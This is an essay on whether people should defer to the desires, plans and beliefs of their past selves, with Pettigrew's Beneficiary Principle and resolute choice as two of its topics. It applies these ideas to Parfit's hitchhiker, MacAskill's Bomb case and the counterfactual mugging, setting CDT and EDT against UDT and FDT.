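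Roshni's grandmother kept her values until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that if Blandine is made up of successive selves, none of the earlier selves abandoned anything, because each still loved music when it ceased to exist. Much of the argument depends on this reply, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks of Blandine as a single person who changed her mind. On that view, she made the sacrifices and received the benefits herself, so she has no benefactor to thank.

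Another explanation of the difference is that desires reflect beliefs about what is worth doing. Blandine has already taken her younger self's reasons into account, while Roshni may have something to learn from her grandmother's. Pettigrew objects that the grandmother's opinion would then be just as useful if she had never sacrificed anything, although her sacrifices do seem to make a difference. That is a fair objection, but the sacrifices and the beliefs could both matter. People may respect their younger selves' ambitions partly because they suspect those selves were right, and that suspicion is one of the present self's beliefs.

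### From permission to obligation

To refute Brandt, it is enough to show that Blandine may count her past desires, but Pettigrew argues that she must. His Beneficiary Principle holds that a present self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves has an obligation to give their preferences some weight. The more the past selves gave up, the stronger the obligation and the higher the minimum weight. The obligation is also stronger if the present self sought the benefit or could have refused it. Pettigrew is less sure whether the size of the benefit matters, because if two strangers spend an afternoon looking for your lost son, you seem to owe no more to the one who happens to find him than to the other.

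The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to principles of this sort by arguing that nobody can throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Blandine is in a worse position than those householders, since she can't hand back her education. Pettigrew answers that a person can have obligations she never agreed to, some of which nobody may enforce. He imagines a group whose members take turns being the only one who can make decisions. Whoever has that role should consider the others. This is plausible, but the others are still around to live with the results, unlike Blandine's younger selves. If the comparison did work, it would also support considering past selves who had sacrificed nothing.

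Pettigrew's definition of a sacrifice causes more trouble. He wants to prevent people from creating debts by doing unwanted favours, so he counts an act as a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect compensation and wouldn't receive any if her intentions were fulfilled. Otherwise it is an investment. If young Blandine practised every evening to become a musician, she was investing, and her older self owes her nothing under the principle. She made a sacrifice only if she was trying to leave her older self in a good position to choose.

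Most of what people do for a youthful ambition seems to count as investment under this test. If Blandine's younger self was working to give her a free choice, joining the band is not obviously the best way to thank her. She might have hoped for music and still wanted the older woman to decide for herself, just as a grandmother can hope that a child goes to university without educating her for that purpose. Her preference would then deserve some consideration, but she already ranked it below the older woman's freedom. Hare's small boy presumably gave up nothing for the railways, so the principle would not require the scholar to consider the boy's ambition.

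In a short 2021 essay, Pettigrew is more cautious. He writes that "perhaps" one has an obligation to take past selves' values into account, describes it as a debt of gratitude, and says that it does not determine exactly how much weight each self is owed.

### How much say should the past have?

One way to set the weights would be to give every self the same weight, but then a person's past would count for more and more as she aged. If we count one self for each year from the age of twenty, a woman of sixty who expects to live to eighty has forty past selves, one present self and twenty future ones, so her past has about two thirds of the total weight. If she had wanted the same thing for those forty years and had just stopped, she would usually have to carry on as if she still wanted it.

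Pettigrew rejects any requirement to give all of one's selves equal weight because it would alienate people from their own decisions. He shares few memories, beliefs or values with the man he was twenty years ago, and a theory that made him serve that man as much as himself would feel like demands from outside. Equal weights have the advantage of staying the same throughout life, whereas always giving the present self extra weight makes the weights shift over time and leaves a person open to the same losing trades as someone whose taste in fruit changes overnight. Pettigrew accepts this because he denies that being open to such losses makes someone irrational.

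He suggests weighting other selves by how closely the present self is connected to them through sacrifice, shared memories and beliefs, and shared values. When comparing values, he considers only those that bear on the decision. This protects people from being ruled by their youthful desires, but it also removes much of the past's influence. A past self that agrees with the present one about the options, given today's beliefs, gets a high weight but doesn't change the decision. If it disagrees, that disagreement lowers its weight. A past desire is therefore most likely to change a decision when the past self sacrificed a lot and the present self is close to undecided, as Roshni was.

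A person might also honour her past desires to set an example for her future self. If she wants her present values to count when she is sixty, she has some reason to respect what she wanted at twenty, but only if her older self is likely to follow the example. Writing down her reasons, or putting money where she can't easily get at it, would probably work better. The argument also gives her no reason to honour a desire that she would be glad for a later self to outgrow. Plans and promises she made at twenty raise further questions, because a promise may bind her even if the desire behind it doesn't count.

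Parfit asked only whether he had a reason to *try to write poems*. Trying would be a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a doctorate to drive trains, and even a small weight on the old desire might justify giving up a free afternoon. But the young Parfit's desire was to be a poet. If the older Parfit believes that writing on an occasional afternoon won't make him one, the old desire gives him very little reason to do it.

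## Should one carry out what a past self planned or would have promised?

A woman who made a plan at twenty may find at forty that her only remaining reason to carry it out is that she made it. Decision theorists often use a case from Parfit to ask whether that reason is enough. A traveller's car breaks down in the desert, and he will die unless the only other driver nearby takes him to town. He has no money with him and can pay her only once they arrive. He cannot deceive people, so his promise to pay will convince her only if he means to keep it.

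In the now-standard version, the driver can predict what the traveller will do, and she rescues him only because she foresees that he will give her $1,000 in town. When they get there, he stands at a cash machine. Nobody can make him pay, and he will never see her again.

### What the man in the desert wanted

Concern for the welfare of his past self in the desert gives the traveller no reason to pay the driver. That past self was thirsty and frightened until the driver stopped, and paying now will not make his afternoon any better or worse.

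However much weight the traveller gives to his desert self's desires, they don't favour paying. The desert self would gladly have given $1,000 to live, but the traveller, now in town, believes he will live whether or not he pays. If the desert self had supposed that he was already safe, he too would have preferred to keep the money.

The two selves disagree only when they evaluate policies. Suppose that staying alive is worth $1 million to the traveller and that the driver predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time. If his policy is to pay, he has a 99 per cent chance of reaching town $1,000 poorer, so the policy is worth $989,010. If his policy is to keep the money, she rescues him only when she makes a mistake, so the policy is worth $10,000. Because his life is worth so much more to him than the payment, paying is the better policy even if she is right only 50.1 per cent of the time. If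 he defers to the desert self's standpoint, he should therefore pay, as UDT and FDT also recommend. Followers of CDT and EDT keep the money, for the same reasons that they take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

The traveller might also pay out of gratitude, or because he gave his word. But he would owe both to the driver, and he could owe them to someone who had predicted nothing. He may not owe her much gratitude anyway, because she helped him for money, which by Pettigrew's test makes the rescue an investment and not a sacrifice. We can test whether the past self has any authority of its own by supposing that the traveller cares only about his life and his money, and that he never promised her anything.

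### Going to the bar without drinking

The theory of choice over time offers several ways to deal with a plan that one will later want to abandon. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. Suppose she rates her possible evenings as follows, with one set of ratings for when she is at home and another for when she is in the bar and tempted:

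| | At home | In the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Bar, no drinking | 10 | 5 |
| Staying at home | 6 | 3 |
| Bar, drinking | 0 | 8 |

*Sophisticated choice* means predicting what one will do later, treating that as fixed, and choosing the best remaining option. A sophisticated chooser expects to drink if she goes to the bar, so she stays at home and gets 6. *Binding* means changing the later situation so that one can't, or won't want to, abandon the plan. If she leaves her money with a friend, which lowers her payoff by 1, she can go to the bar and get 9. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and then carrying it out because one has made it. A resolute chooser goes to the bar, drinks nothing and gets 10.

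A sophisticated chooser in the desert would foresee that he will keep the money. The driver would foresee this too and leave him there. If the chooser could sign a binding contract to pay, he would do so and survive. A resolute chooser would plan to pay and then pay.

The two cases also differ in that the drinker's desires change when she enters the bar, while the traveller's stay the same. At home, she prefers a sober evening in the bar to a drunken one by 10, but once there she prefers drinking by 3. If the two scales are comparable, giving her earlier self more than 3/13 (about 0.23) of the total weight is enough to keep her sober. No weight on his earlier self would make the traveller pay, so his case is a better test of whether a plan can give someone a reason that his desires do not.

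Resolute choice needs some limit, since nobody should carry out every plan she has ever made. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), David Gauthier proposed that it is rational to carry out a plan only if one can still expect to do better by completing it than by never having adopted it. The drinker's plan passes this test because, even when tempted, she rates a sober evening in the bar at 5 and an evening at home at 3. If temptation made the sober evening miserable enough for her to rate it at 2, the plan would fail the test and she could drop it. The traveller's plan passes easily, since losing $1,000 is much better than dying in the desert.

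Gauthier's own example, adapted from Hume, has the same structure. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that. Both do better if they help each other harvest, but the neighbour will help next week only if he expects help in return. Once the neighbour has helped, the first farmer gains nothing by returning the help if they will never deal with each other again. By Gauthier's test he should still help, because even after doing so he is better off than if he had harvested alone.

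But under this test, someone who threatens revenge that would hurt her too, and fails to deter anyone, should not carry out the threat, because she would have done better never to make it. For the same reason, an agent who loses the coin toss in the counterfactual mugging does not have to pay.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a harder case for Gauthier's test. You will receive a large sum of money tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. Since the prize depends only on the intention, you will have no reason to drink by the afternoon, and if you realise this tonight, you may be unable to form the intention. Gauthier's test allows you to drink, since a day's illness plus the prize is better than neither. But it is less clear what would motivate you to drink once you have the money.

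*Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) suggests that a resolution is a kind of promise to yourself, which creates a new reason to drink. The rules forbid outside incentives, such as a bet with a friend, so this reason has to come from you. But the person who receives a promise can cancel it, so if you made the promise to yourself, you can release yourself in the afternoon. You might avoid this by saying that you made it to your *past self*, who is no longer around to release you. But last night's self wanted the prize and didn't want to be ill, so that self would have released you too if the prize had already been in the bank.

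### Meacham's rule

The traveller, the drinker and the person offered the toxin would all benefit from being able to bind themselves. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a disaster does not count against a decision theory if the theory leads to it only for people who lack this ability. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he has offered every piece within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. But if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will have to leave the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10.

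Taking any one piece cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so she is better off taking it whatever she does about the others. By this reasoning she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in the garden.

Meacham calls their claim the Binding Principle and rejects it, because giving Eve a way to bind herself adds to her options and so changes the problem. Doing well in that new problem doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in the original one. It would be an excuse if no theory could do better without binding, but Meacham shows that one can by constructing a rule that tells an agent to do what she *would have* bound herself to do. The existence of this rule is therefore part of his case against the principle.

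The rule evaluates *comprehensive strategies*, which specify an act for every decision problem the agent could face. The value of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum is over all the ways w that the world could be. Here, ic(w : S) is the agent's *initial* credence, or degree of belief, in w on the supposition that she follows S, and iu(w) is her initial utility for w. She finds a strategy with the highest value and does what it prescribes for her present situation. Meacham calls this *cohesive decision theory*. It allows Eve to stop after finitely many pieces without binding herself, and it would have the traveller pay.

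McClennen's chooser carries out a plan she has actually made, whereas Meacham's rule requires no plan, foresight or willpower. Under Meacham's rule, the traveller should pay even if he never thought about paying until he saw the cash machine, because a policy of paying is what he would have committed himself to. An agent who follows the rule therefore defers to her past standpoint. As written, though, the rule uses her initial desires as well as her initial beliefs, so Blandine would have to choose between physics and music by whatever she wanted when her life began. Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's current utilities and her best estimate of her initial credences. Under that version she defers only to her old beliefs, which is enough to make the traveller pay.

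People often object that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current beliefs. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility by her current beliefs. His reply does not show that his own rule is right, and he thinks the rule must be judged by its verdicts on particular cases.

He grants that some of these verdicts are counterintuitive. Under the rule, the alcoholic should go to the bar even if she expects to drink there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. If she does drink, she gets 0 by the ratings she had at home, when she could have had 6. Going to the bar is good advice only for someone who will follow the rest of the strategy. Sophisticated choice gives up the best evening but protects her from the worst one. A defender of Meacham's rule can say that the mistake lies in the drinking, but that is little help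 to someone who is deciding whether to go out and expects to drink if she does.

### Earlier selves as other people

Another response to these cases is to deny that a past self's plans have any special authority. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, describes Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while a conference of physicists with the same range of opinions seems fine. Hedden thinks the only difference is that the physicists have different evidence, and that they too would have to agree if they all had the same evidence. On this view, the example doesn't show that a person has to agree with herself in a way that she doesn't have to agree with other people.

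He defends two theses. According to *Synchronicity*, the attitudes you ought to have at one time don't depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times, though past attitudes can matter indirectly by affecting your present state of mind. According to *Impartiality*, your beliefs about what you think at other times play the same role as your beliefs about what other people think.

Hedden supports the first of these theses on the grounds that being rational means responding sensibly to your own perspective, which consists of your present mental state. He also appeals to a case in which a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. To work out what the Los Angeles duplicate should believe, we need to know what evidence she has, but not whether she is the woman from New York. Hedden concludes that the requirements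 of rationality should not mention personal identity.

That paper is about belief, but DiGiovanni applies the same view to choice in an essay criticising updateless decision theory. On this view, you before the boxes open and you afterwards are different decision-makers, who mostly share values but have different evidence. The later one may need to coordinate with the earlier one, as she might with anybody else, but has no duty to carry out the earlier one's plan. If the two do worse together than they could have, the loss results from both their decisions, and neither fully controlled it. By this reasoning, the traveller who has reached town may keep his money. If the driver foresees that and leaves him in the desert, the traveller's problem was that he couldn't control what his later self would do in town.

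DiGiovanni distinguishes *intending* from *binding* in response to the objection that the man in the desert can simply decide to pay. If an earlier self can make a later one pay, it should, and no special theory of rationality is needed to justify this. But merely intending to pay doesn't guarantee payment, and it doesn't oblige the later self to follow through, any more than declaring your support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it.

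People get themselves to the gym by resolving to go, which seems to show that intentions can bind. DiGiovanni thinks such intentions work by changing what the later self wants. After working up the willpower to exercise, a person would rather carry on than go home. Someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret will feel guilty if she tells it. DiGiovanni finds it much harder to imagine working himself up to leave $1,000 in an open box and then feeling worse about taking it. That may be true of the boxes, but people vary, and a man who has just escaped death may well find it easy to hand over $1,000. Whether he could have bound himself by resolving to pay depends partly on his psychology.

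DiGiovanni also answers a challenge from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith suspects that attractive versions of EDT require something like following the policy one would have wanted to commit to before learning some of what one now knows. He says that in the desert he would be willing to rig up a bomb that would blow off his arm if he got to town and didn't pay. He therefore asks why he shouldn't skip the "expensive faff with the bomb" and just pay.

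In reply, DiGiovanni imagines that your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that your mother burn $5. It would be odd to ask why she doesn't burn the money, since you are already safe and burning it would do nothing for you. The bomb was worth rigging because it would have affected whether the driver stopped, but the payment comes too late to affect that.

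The comparison leaves out the driver's prediction. If she had rescued you only because she foresaw that your mother would burn $5, your mother's refusal would look less obviously sensible, though DiGiovanni could still say that your survival no longer depends on what your mother does. But this version is so close to the original that anyone who thinks the traveller should pay will probably think your mother should burn the money. The reply does show that wanting to be bound when you are in the desert is different from being bound once you are in town, a difference Carlsmith's question doesn't address.

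DiGiovanni accepts that it might be worth convincing yourself in advance that updateless choice is rational, but he worries that people overestimate what their intentions achieve. Someone who could still have decided otherwise has not committed herself, and she may pay in town without having had the benefit of a commitment. This defence also would not cover commitments that no past self could have made.

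### Loyalty and the Bomb case

Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that the two sides are answering different questions: which choice is rational (decision theory), and how people should bind their future selves to choices that will be irrational when the time comes (what he calls commitment theory). He proposes making one general commitment, as soon as possible, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. A traveller who has done this will think in town that paying is irrational, but will pay anyway because refusing would feel like betraying his past self.

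On this reading, FDT describes a kind of loyalty, and its followers don't have to claim that a choice can influence the past. Schmied says the concrete recommendations are the same. He thinks the reading fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it tries to set aside.

An earlier problem for the general commitment is that intending to pay is not the same as being bound to pay. If the commitment has changed the traveller so much that he can't refuse, he has nothing left to decide, and DiGiovanni can agree that he bound himself. If he can still refuse, he needs a reason to pay, and the two sides disagree about whether his past self's wishes give him one. Schmied points out that people do get up early because they told themselves to the night before. This makes it plausible that people can commit themselves in this way, but it doesn't show that someone who finds she can break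 such a commitment would be wrong to do so.

Schmied tests loyalty on a case that the philosopher William MacAskill devised for *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and put nothing there otherwise. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

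MacAskill thinks you should obviously take Right, as both CDT and EDT recommend. FDT recommends Left because, if your decision procedure produced "Left", the simulation would have produced it too, and the Left box would be harmless and free. MacAskill objects that FDT's recommendation violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you are certain what each option will give you, you should take the best one.

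The original description does not specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. In Schmied's version, the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing one, and taking Right means a few hours of cleaning up glitter instead of paying $100. At MacAskill's price, a policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb costs you $100 almost every time. With a policy of taking Left, you pay nothing, and you die only if the predictor makes a mistake, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. If you value your life at $10 million, that risk has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁷. A past self who knew only the set-up would choose the policy of taking Left unless they valued their life at more than $10²⁶, but deferring to that past self once you see the bomb means burning to death.

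Schmied's imagined agent accepts this. Terrified and in tears, she takes Left because she thinks being unlucky doesn't entitle her to betray her past self. But it is hard to see how taking Right would be a betrayal. Her past self wanted to live and would have liked to save $100. If that self had known there was a bomb in the box, she would have begged the present one to take Right. The traveller's past self would also have sided with his present one, but the traveller stands to lose $1,000 rather than his life.

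The cases differ under Gauthier's test. The traveller is better off paying than if he had never planned to pay. The woman who burns is far worse off than if she had never planned to take Left, because without that plan she would have lost at most $100. A resolute chooser who accepts Gauthier's condition can therefore pay the driver and still take Right.

Someone who simply values loyalty to her past selves can do the same. She might care about it enough to give up $1,000 but not enough to die for it. The driver would foresee that she will pay and would rescue her. The predictor in the Bomb case would foresee that she will take Right, and she would lose $100. Limited loyalty gets her nearly everything that unlimited loyalty would, and it fits how people treat their other commitments. It cannot justify FDT's verdict, though, because FDT sets no limit on what one may have to give up.

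The Bomb case may be weaker evidence against deference than it looks. People's intuitions about odds of one in a trillion trillion are unreliable, and anyone who seemed to face this choice would have more reason to think she had misunderstood the set-up than that the predictor had made a mistake. Schmied mentions this but sets it aside because the case stipulates what the agent believes. If we accept the stipulation, taking Left is the better policy in advance, but the objection is that the agent is no longer choosing in advance.

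### Should beliefs be loyal?

Hedden's view also faces a challenge about belief, where the idea that the past should constrain the present is more familiar. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that what it is rational to believe now depends on what one believed before, not just on one's present evidence. Suppose you build a machine that will make a perfect copy of your kitchen with you sitting in it. On Monday you are confident that you once went to school. By Friday the machine has made the copy, and the person in it has the same apparent memories as you. If your evidence fits being either person equally well, and you proportion your beliefs to that evidence alone, you should now be about 50 per cent confident that you ever went to school.

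Schwarz thinks you should stay confident. You knew on Monday that there would soon be a copy, and you didn't take that as a reason to doubt your childhood. Nothing unexpected has happened since. If you do become unsure, you can also lose money to someone who knows no more than you do. On Monday he sells you a ticket for $0.90 that pays $1 if you went to school. On Saturday he offers you $0.60 for it, and since you now value it at about $0.50, you sell, losing $0.30 whether or not you went to school. Worse, you could make yourself believe almost anything you liked. If you found a lump in your neck that might be cancer, you could have someone make a hundred copies of you with harmless lumps, and then become confident that yours was harmless.

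A believer in time-slice rationality can reply that the lost $0.30 results from two agents' bets, as DiGiovanni says of other losses over time. The lump is harder to explain away, because it looks like self-deception no matter who ends up with the belief. Some philosophers still accept that the original should become unsure. Adam Elga reached that conclusion about Dr Evil, a villain who learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him.

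Hedden's view gets much of its appeal from the question of why your own old beliefs should have more authority than anyone else's. Schwarz thinks this misunderstands the requirement, which governs how beliefs should change over time. On his account, your earlier beliefs matter because the change starts from them, not because you should look up what you used to think and adopt it. He imagines a creature stitched together from one-second slices of different rational people, in random order. Nobody would call the whole creature a rational agent, even though each slice might be perfectly coherent.

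Schwarz also gives an example in which you see someone put two apples into an empty box and then take one out. You should believe that one is left, which requires you to retain the information that there were two. Hedden can accept most of this, since he allows past attitudes to matter through present memories. They disagree about someone who has forgotten that there were two apples. Schwarz says that an ideally rational agent would not forget, though he allows that forgetting can be reasonable for people with limited minds.

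Schwarz's account also suggests an answer to Hedden's case of the woman with two duplicates. The requirement can apply whenever one state of belief develops out of another, even if they belong to different people. Schwarz holds that the people who result from a division should carry on from the original's beliefs even if the original did not survive. So a past copy could constrain what one ought to believe even if that copy was someone else. Schwarz does not extend this to the newly made copy in the kitchen, and admits that it is not obvious where to draw the line.

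None of this commits Schwarz to paying the driver, or conflicts with his view that one should take both boxes when one can see into them. The traveller in town has kept his beliefs from the desert and added the news that he is safe, as Schwarz's view requires. Even in the desert, he knew he would rather keep the $1,000 once he was out of danger, so he can respect everything his past self believed and still refuse to pay.

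## In the counterfactual mugging, what does valuing the past self change?

The traveller in the desert was rescued in return for his $1,000, and the driver would have left him to die if she had foreseen that he would keep the money. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a person who gets nothing for her money, so she has no such reason to be grateful.

Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. It also says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on tails. You know that Omega never lies.

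Nesov rules out most of the ordinary reasons for paying. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't hope to do better next time. You heard about the deal only after the coin had landed, so you couldn't have signed a contract that would cost you $1,000 if you refused. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics the universe keeps splitting into branches, but Nesov specifies that the coin landed tails in almost all of them, so almost no version of you saw heads. If you pay, you get "no real benefit from it, only counterfactual benefit".

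### Before and after the toss

Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails has an expected value of

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing.

The first calculation doesn't require Omega to be infallible. Suppose a policy of paying raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by d. On average, you then gain 0.5 × d × $10,000 and lose $50, so the policy is worth having if d is more than one percentage point. Wei Dai first proposed UDT in the post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which uses the mugging as its first example and also requires only that paying make the prediction sufficiently more likely.

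An agent that follows UDT pays, while agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse because paying after the toss is a pure loss. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains this with smaller sums. LessWrong calls CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent here, since the same agents would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss.

### How much deference is enough?

Suppose the person facing Omega cares about her earlier self, as she was this morning before the coin toss. Concern for that self's welfare gives her no more reason to pay than it gave the traveller, and giving weight to that self's desires doesn't give her a reason to pay either.

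She wanted money this morning and she wants it now. Given what she knows now, including that the coin landed tails, keeping the $100 serves both desires.

The answer changes if she gives weight to how her past self would have *ranked the two policies*, with its own belief that heads and tails were equally likely. That self would have preferred paying by $4,950, and she now prefers refusing by $100. If the old ranking has weight w, paying comes out ahead when

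w × 4,950 > (1 − w) × 100, that is, when w > 100/5,050,

or about 2 per cent. The trouble with comparing two selves' utilities doesn't arise here, as long as a dollar matters equally to her at both times. The sum is only an illustration, since UDT gives the prior ranking all the weight, but it shows how little deference would be enough. Chris Leong, who has written several pieces on the mugging, mentions a related argument: if you think there is even a 1 in 50 chance that your case for refusing is wrong, you should pay. He sets it aside because it tells you how to hedge when you are unsure of the right answer, and he wanted to know what the right answer is.

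Mixing the two rankings in this way has the same effect as pretending that heads still has a probability of w/2. At the threshold, someone who is certain of tails acts as if there were about a 1 per cent chance of heads. In most problems this apparent mistake would not affect the decision, because the old policy and today's beliefs would lead to the same choice. The choices differ here because Omega's payment on heads depends on what she would do on tails.

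It is also hard to say what the old ranking was, because this morning's self had never heard of Omega and so had no view about paying. We can say at most how it would have ranked the policies if it had considered them, and that depends on what else it would have considered. One of Nesov's readers imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the past self expected to meet one of the two, No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better when p is above about a third.

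She can't dismiss No-mega just because she has met Omega, since deferring to her old probabilities means not updating them on that meeting. A defender of paying can answer that nobody has any reason to expect a No-mega, or can add to the story that this morning's self would have expected Omega if it had expected anyone. Both answers seem reasonable, but the $4,950 depends on accepting one of them.

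### The self who would have won

You might instead pay out of concern for your *counterfactual self*, the version of you who would have seen the coin land heads. That version shares a past self with you but is not one of your past selves. The two of you are like the two people who result from Parfit's divided brain, except that only one of you exists.

If a dollar for the counterfactual self matters to you c times as much as a dollar for yourself, you should pay when 10,000c exceeds 100, which means when c is above 1 per cent. This calculation is also an illustration, and it assumes that your act determines what the other self receives. An orthodox follower of CDT will reject that assumption, because nothing she does in a world where the coin landed tails can cause a payment in a world where it landed heads. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) therefore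 concludes that intrinsic preferences about counterfactual worlds can lead followers of EDT to pay, but not followers of CDT. It says the same of followers of timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.

In this problem, giving the old ranking a weight of w has the same effect as caring about the counterfactual self with a weight of c = w/(2 − w). An observer who saw someone pay therefore could not tell whether she was deferring to her past self or being generous to a self that never existed. When w is 1, so is c, and the winner's dollars count for as much as the loser's. Demski and colleagues similarly describe UDT as utilitarian concern for the total welfare of one's possible selves.

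The two reasons face different objections, though. It is hard to see why anyone should care about a person who isn't real. One answer is that every possible world exists, so somebody does get the $10,000. *Disentangling four motivations* grants that one could then dispute whether this is caring about a *counterfactual* world. For someone who doesn't believe that every possible world exists, the preference is about how things would have gone, and people do seem to have such preferences. A woman may care a lot about whether her husband would have nursed her through an illness she never had. But she probably cares because of what she would learn about her actual husband, rather than for the sake of the sick person she might have been.

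Leong makes the more damaging point that even if it is reasonable to care about counterfactual selves, we can imagine an agent who doesn't, just as we can imagine one who enjoys being hit on the head with a hammer. Caring about counterfactual selves might explain why some people pay, but it doesn't show that anyone who doesn't care is making a mistake by refusing.

One could also suppose that a follower of UDT cares only about the actual world, and especially about following her fixed rule, as some people care about keeping promises for its own sake. She loses $100 but thinks doing right was worth it. This makes her easier to understand, but it changes the problem, because paying can't leave her worse off if the $100 stands for everything she values, including the satisfaction of doing right.

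### Leong and Demski on deciding in advance

The best-known argument for paying is that you would have committed yourself to it if you had known about the deal. In an online debate that began in December 2019, Leong replied that you didn't know and didn't commit yourself, so you still have to explain why you should act as if you had. He contrasts the mugging with Newcomb's problem, where you will find the million if you act as if you had committed yourself to taking one box. In the mugging, once Omega is asking you for $100, you do better to act as if you had made no commitment, and if you act that way, it turns out that you hadn't. Defenders of taking one box often say that rational agents should win, whatever style of reasoning that requires, but Leong points out that in the mugging you can win by refusing to pay.

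Abram Demski defended paying. He said that when he thinks about how to make decisions, he is partly thinking about how he would like to make them in future, and he would like to be someone who pays. He counts it against a way of deciding if it would have him commit to one act beforehand and then choose another when the time came.

Leong accepted this for muggings that haven't happened yet, and was happy to commit to paying in them. He was asking about a mugging already in progress, with a victim who had never thought about such things. He argued that it doesn't help to tell her that payers do better on average, because the average includes the world where the coin landed heads. Whether she should take that world into account is the point in dispute, so the argument is circular.

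Demski answered that he wasn't relying on the average in that way. He and Leong were discussing the mugging ahead of time, and neither had seen a coin land tails. To them both outcomes were possible, as the description of the problem requires, and paying was the better policy. He thought Leong was the one begging the question, by insisting that only the world where the coin landed tails should count.

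Demski also conceded that if people generally did decision theory to help with a decision they already faced, Leong's argument would make sense and his own would not. This seems to me to be exactly where they disagree, because people do decision theory for both purposes.

 

Someone who considers the case before the coin is tossed has a reason to become the kind of person who pays, if she can. Demski would judge a way of deciding by the expected value of adopting it now. By that standard, someone who first considers the case after the coin has landed should keep the $100 and then become the kind of person who pays, in case she meets another Omega.

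Demski replied that everyone who makes a decision has already been shaped by evolution, upbringing and earlier reflection, and he sees no difference in principle between that shaping and thinking ahead. An agent with no history might do anything, and he wouldn't call its choice right or wrong. This makes Leong's victim seem less realistic, but it doesn't show that she ought to pay, because her history might have made her someone who refuses. Demski granted that an agent could reasonably refuse a few muggings before it learned to pay. Leong thought this came close to conceding the point, since his question was about someone who faces only one.

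Neither side denies that it is good to be a payer before the toss, but they disagree about whether this makes paying rational afterwards. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* starts from the standard view that being irrational is sometimes an advantage. In one example, Stormy is thinking of blackmailing Donald. Paying her would hurt him less than exposing her, because exposing her would also make his own secret public. If she knew that he would irrationally expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. On this view, a payer has a profitable disposition that makes her do something irrational when the coin lands tails. Demski and colleagues hold instead that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one.

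Leong did come to favor paying, but because of a symmetric version of the case, in which Omega asks for money whichever way the coin lands.

### A hand for a life

Many people find it easy to say they would give Omega $100. Leong asked Demski to imagine losing a hand instead. If the coin had landed the other way, the reward would have been having his life saved. Most people would presumably give up a hand to live, so agreeing to give it up is still the better policy beforehand. But the person who has to give up the hand is not in danger of dying, and Leong thought that person would be very tempted to keep it.

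Demski compared this with a bond between two people. Suppose someone would risk great harm to save your life because she trusts you to do the same for her. If her life is then in danger and you can save her by sacrificing your hand, you might think it a fair bargain, since it could have been your life at stake. He thought the same reasoning could apply to a situation that might have arisen but didn't. Leong replied that this won't persuade someone who is selfish towards her counterfactual selves. The comparison is also imperfect because the friend will die if you refuse, whereas no one is in danger in the mugging.

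A reader of Nesov's post proposed a gentler comparison. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets with a prize of $10,000, and only two are left, one of them the winner. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for $100. Most people would pay him, and the odds and amounts are the same as Omega's. But Bob, unlike Omega, spent $100 trying to do you a favour, and you will want to stay friends with him. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the prize if he had expected you not to repay him. What you owe Bob, like a debt to the driver in the desert, doesn't depend on your past self's authority.

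The higher stakes do separate full deference from the milder attitudes. If you lose L on tails and would have gained G on heads, paying comes out ahead when w is above 2L/(G + L), or when c is above L/G. With a prize of $10,000, the thresholds are:

| Loss on tails | Weight needed on the old ranking (w) | Concern needed for the counterfactual self (c) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | 1% |
| $1,000 | 18% | 10% |
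| $5,000 | 67% | 50% |
| $9,000 | 95% | 90% |

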